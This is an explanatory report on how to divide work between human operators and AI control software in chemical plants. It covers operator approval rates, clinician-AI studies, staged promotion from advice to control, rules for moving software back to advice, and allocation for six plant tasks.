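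Feedback may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. Explanations were associated with better combined performance when participants also learned how their decisions had turned out, and with worse performance when they did not. A plant could apply this cheaply by showing operators, a day or a week later, whether the proposals they approved or rejected had been right.

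The most useful data for the approval inequality come from medicine. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a condition for a person and an AI together to outperform either alone. Half of this condition is the approval inequality with equal costs and no delay, which requires people to correct more AI errors than they introduce by overriding its right answers. They also examined seven studies in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and made a final decision. Their counts give the following rates.

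| Diagnosis | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% |
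| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% |

In the last three studies, clinicians and AI together did better than either alone, and these are the same three in which the clinicians were better than the AI. The rates for colorectal lesions are very close to the 40% and 5% in the illustration, while in the other studies people spoiled correct answers more often. At these rates, with software that was right 98% of the time, an error would have to be between 6 and 30 times as bad as a wrongful rejection for human approval to be worthwhile.

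Operators may have an advantage over the clinicians, who judged scans, traces and videos, because an operator can send someone to look at the valve. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may have been easier or harder to spot than those of a real one. The averages also count every error equally, but in a plant some errors do much more harm than others. A person who lowers the average score can still be worth having if the few errors they catch would have burst a tank.

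### Fixed, adaptive and staged allocation

Most plants divide the work between the operator and the control system once, at the design stage. A fixed division is easy to teach and to include in a risk calculation, because everyone knows which of the two is responsible for each valve. But it leaves the operator with too little to do on a quiet night and too much during a process upset.

Adaptive automation is meant to correct this by giving the software more of the work when the operator is busy and handing it back afterwards. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 experiments and found lower workload (*g* of about 0.5) and somewhat better performance (0.35) and handling of failures (0.3). The comparison groups had either fixed automation or none, so part of the benefit may come from having any automation rather than from adapting it. None of the studies measured whether operators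 kept their skills over the long term.

In Johnson's analysis, shifts worked best when they were triggered by measures of the operator's state, such as workload. Events in the process were the next best trigger. A drop in the operator's performance was the worst, partly because people resented losing control as soon as they made a mistake. But measures of the operator's state are also the hardest trigger to build. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, cite a review that found no reliable way to measure mental workload across different workplaces, and they themselves found no validated system that uses live measurements of workers to reallocate their tasks.

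Letting the operator decide when to hand work to the software is safer than having an event, such as the start of an alarm flood, trigger the change. An event trigger would change the division of work at the busiest moment of the shift, when an operator is most likely to lose track of who controls what. With operator control, someone dealing with one loop could hand three steady ones to the software. In experiments that Johnson cites, people under stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they controlled the switching.

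Staged promotion changes the division of work between operator and software over months instead of minutes. The software first runs silently, then advises, and then controls. At Google's data centres and the Yokkaichi column, the software gave advice before it took control. In a survey of trends, *ACHEMA*, the chemical industry's trade fair, cites a November 2025 poll by NAMUR, an association of automation users. Most participants still placed themselves at level 2 of a five-level scale of autonomy. ACHEMA adds that the highest level is not necessarily the most economical goal, so staged promotion does not have to end in full control.

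No standard yet specifies the tests for each step. *OperAItor* cites an "admissibility standard" for AI agents that act on industrial plants, but that standard is only at version 0.1.0. The following scheme would be reasonable.

| Stage | What the software does | Test for promotion | Grounds for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records proposals that operators do not see | Has met a start-up, a product change and both extremes of weather; reviewers find no dangerous proposal | A new sensor, feed or model restarts the test |
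| Advice | Shows proposals, which the operator accepts or rejects | Measured rates show that approval costs more than it saves; the fallback works in a live test | Operators accept planted errors on the simulator more often than before |
| Narrow control | Acts within tight limits while an operator watches | Months without a serious error; crews stop a failing controller in time on the simulator | More errors or fallbacks than expected |
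| Wider control | Acts within the full approved range | None | As above, or crews stop practising |

When the software and the operator disagree during silent running, plant data show only the results of the operator's choice. Experienced staff have to judge the other option, preferably without knowing which one came from the software.

The advice stage supplies most of the numbers for the approval inequality. The logs show how often the software is right, how often operators reject good proposals, and how long they take. They are much less useful for estimating the share of errors operators catch, because they contain few errors. Software that is right 98% of the time makes about ten mistakes in 500 proposals. If operators catch four, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The plant therefore needs to insert deliberately wrong advice on its training simulator, where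 it can collect a hundred cases in a few weeks.

Before managers let software act without approval, they should write down the conditions for moving it back to advice, because many people will defend a controller that has saved steam for two years. Suppose the plant accepts an error rate of 2% and moves the software back after six or more errors in 100 actions. Software with a 2% error rate would trigger this rule in only about 1.5% of such batches. If the rate had tripled to 6%, the rule would trigger in 56% of them, so it would probably catch the change within two batches. A single error that could have caused an accident should also move the software back to advice.

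Reversing automation also requires operators who can still do the work. If nobody on shift has set the valves by hand for three years, limiting the software to advice leaves the decisions to people who are no longer good at making them. In that case, the plant should use its conventional controller while the crews retrain.

### Advice only, or autonomy

Some suppliers argue that machine learning should only advise operators. Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) says that the most valuable industrial AI today supports operators, and that taking control away from them introduces unnecessary risk. Its example is an assistant for Emerson's Ovation control system that answers questions in ordinary language, finds relevant documents and suggests likely causes of a problem. The assistant does not change the control logic, so engineers can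 still predict what the plant will do. It can also save operators some of the time they spend searching manuals during an upset.

Emerson sells this assistant, and the article includes no measurements. Its argument also depends on operators evaluating the advice. If they approve nearly everything, the software controls the plant in practice, but waiting for approval delays its actions and the operator can be blamed for them. The article describes full autonomy as a longer-term goal, so its objection to full autonomy is mainly about timing.

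Others treat the autonomous plant as something to work towards now. Baldea, Georgiou and colleagues go beyond operator support in *From automated to autonomous process operations* (2025), examining which technologies a fully autonomous chemical plant would need and what stands in the way. *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems*, an earlier paper by Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz, cites two expected changes, fewer skilled workers and stricter safety demands, as reasons for wanting such a plant.

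The shortage of skilled workers strengthens the case for autonomy because it weakens the alternative, in which software advises an operator. A plant that has lost its experienced operators will catch fewer of the software's errors. But it will also have fewer people who can take over when an autonomous system fails, so autonomy solves the staffing problem only where the fallback is automatic too. Borghesan and colleagues themselves call reproducing operators' thinking a key challenge.

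The evidence so far supports neither full automation nor an "advice only" rule for a whole plant. The Yokkaichi column shows that "advice only" is too strict for a narrow, well-tested task. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* reports that the column's owner is looking for more places to use such control, but that most chemical plants still rely on some human oversight. The two sides disagree much less once they name the task, since few people would insist on approving each move of a level controller, and nobody has yet shown that software can handle every upset in a refinery.

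### The criteria applied to six tasks

The ratings in the table are judgements about six tasks at a typical chemical plant. Some could reasonably differ for a plant with slower processes or a better simulator.

| Task | Time available | Wrong action | Check beforehand | Data or simulation | Operator's own information | Skill that could fade | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine optimisation | Minutes to hours | Wastes energy or product; usually reversible | Limits and models | Good | Some, such as maintenance plans | Running the unit by hand | Software acts within limits, operator supervises |
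| Alarm sorting | Seconds | Can bury a vital alarm; reversible if the full list stays open | Only on past floods | Good for common floods | The full alarm list | Reading an unsorted list | Software sorts without approval, but deletes nothing |
| Diagnosis | Minutes | Leads to the wrong remedy | Often, with one more reading | Good for known faults | Field staff and separate gauges | Finding causes | Operator decides, with advice |
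| Recovery from a known fault | Minutes | Costly, partly reversible | Simulation | Good | Some | Manual recovery | Operator approves if time allows; otherwise software acts |
| Unforeseen upset | Varies | Costly and hard to predict | Poor | Little or none | Often the best available | Improvising | Operator decides, software supplies information |
| Emergency shutdown | Seconds to minutes | A false trip costs production; a missed one can kill | Regular tests of the trip | Not needed for a fixed limit | Seldom in time | Restarting safely | Conventional safety system acts, operator can also trip it |

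Operator approval makes the least sense for alarm sorting, because an operator who had to confirm the position of each alarm would have to read them all, which is the work the software is meant to save. Protection comes instead from designing the software to leave critical alarms where they are and keep the rest accessible to the operator.

Software could carry out recovery from a known fault with or without an operator's approval, and the choice depends on the figure of 86% or its local equivalent. On a tank that allows an hour, an operator who rejects the software's plan has time to make another, so the software should wait for approval. On the small tank, the software should at least slow the pump without waiting for approval, because that action is reversible, does little harm if the diagnosis is wrong, and gives the operator time to judge the rest of the plan. Engineers can often split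 a recovery this way, automating the first step that gains time and requiring a person's approval for the step that is hard to reverse.

The hardest distinction to make in practice is between a known fault and an unforeseen upset, because nobody knows at the start which one is happening. Software that always picks the nearest known fault will treat every upset as familiar and may act on that diagnosis. A plant where software carries out recoveries therefore needs a rule for handing over to the operator. The software should stop and call the operator when no known fault fits the readings, or when the plant does not respond to the first step as the simulation predicted. It should do this early enough for the operator to find out what is wrong.
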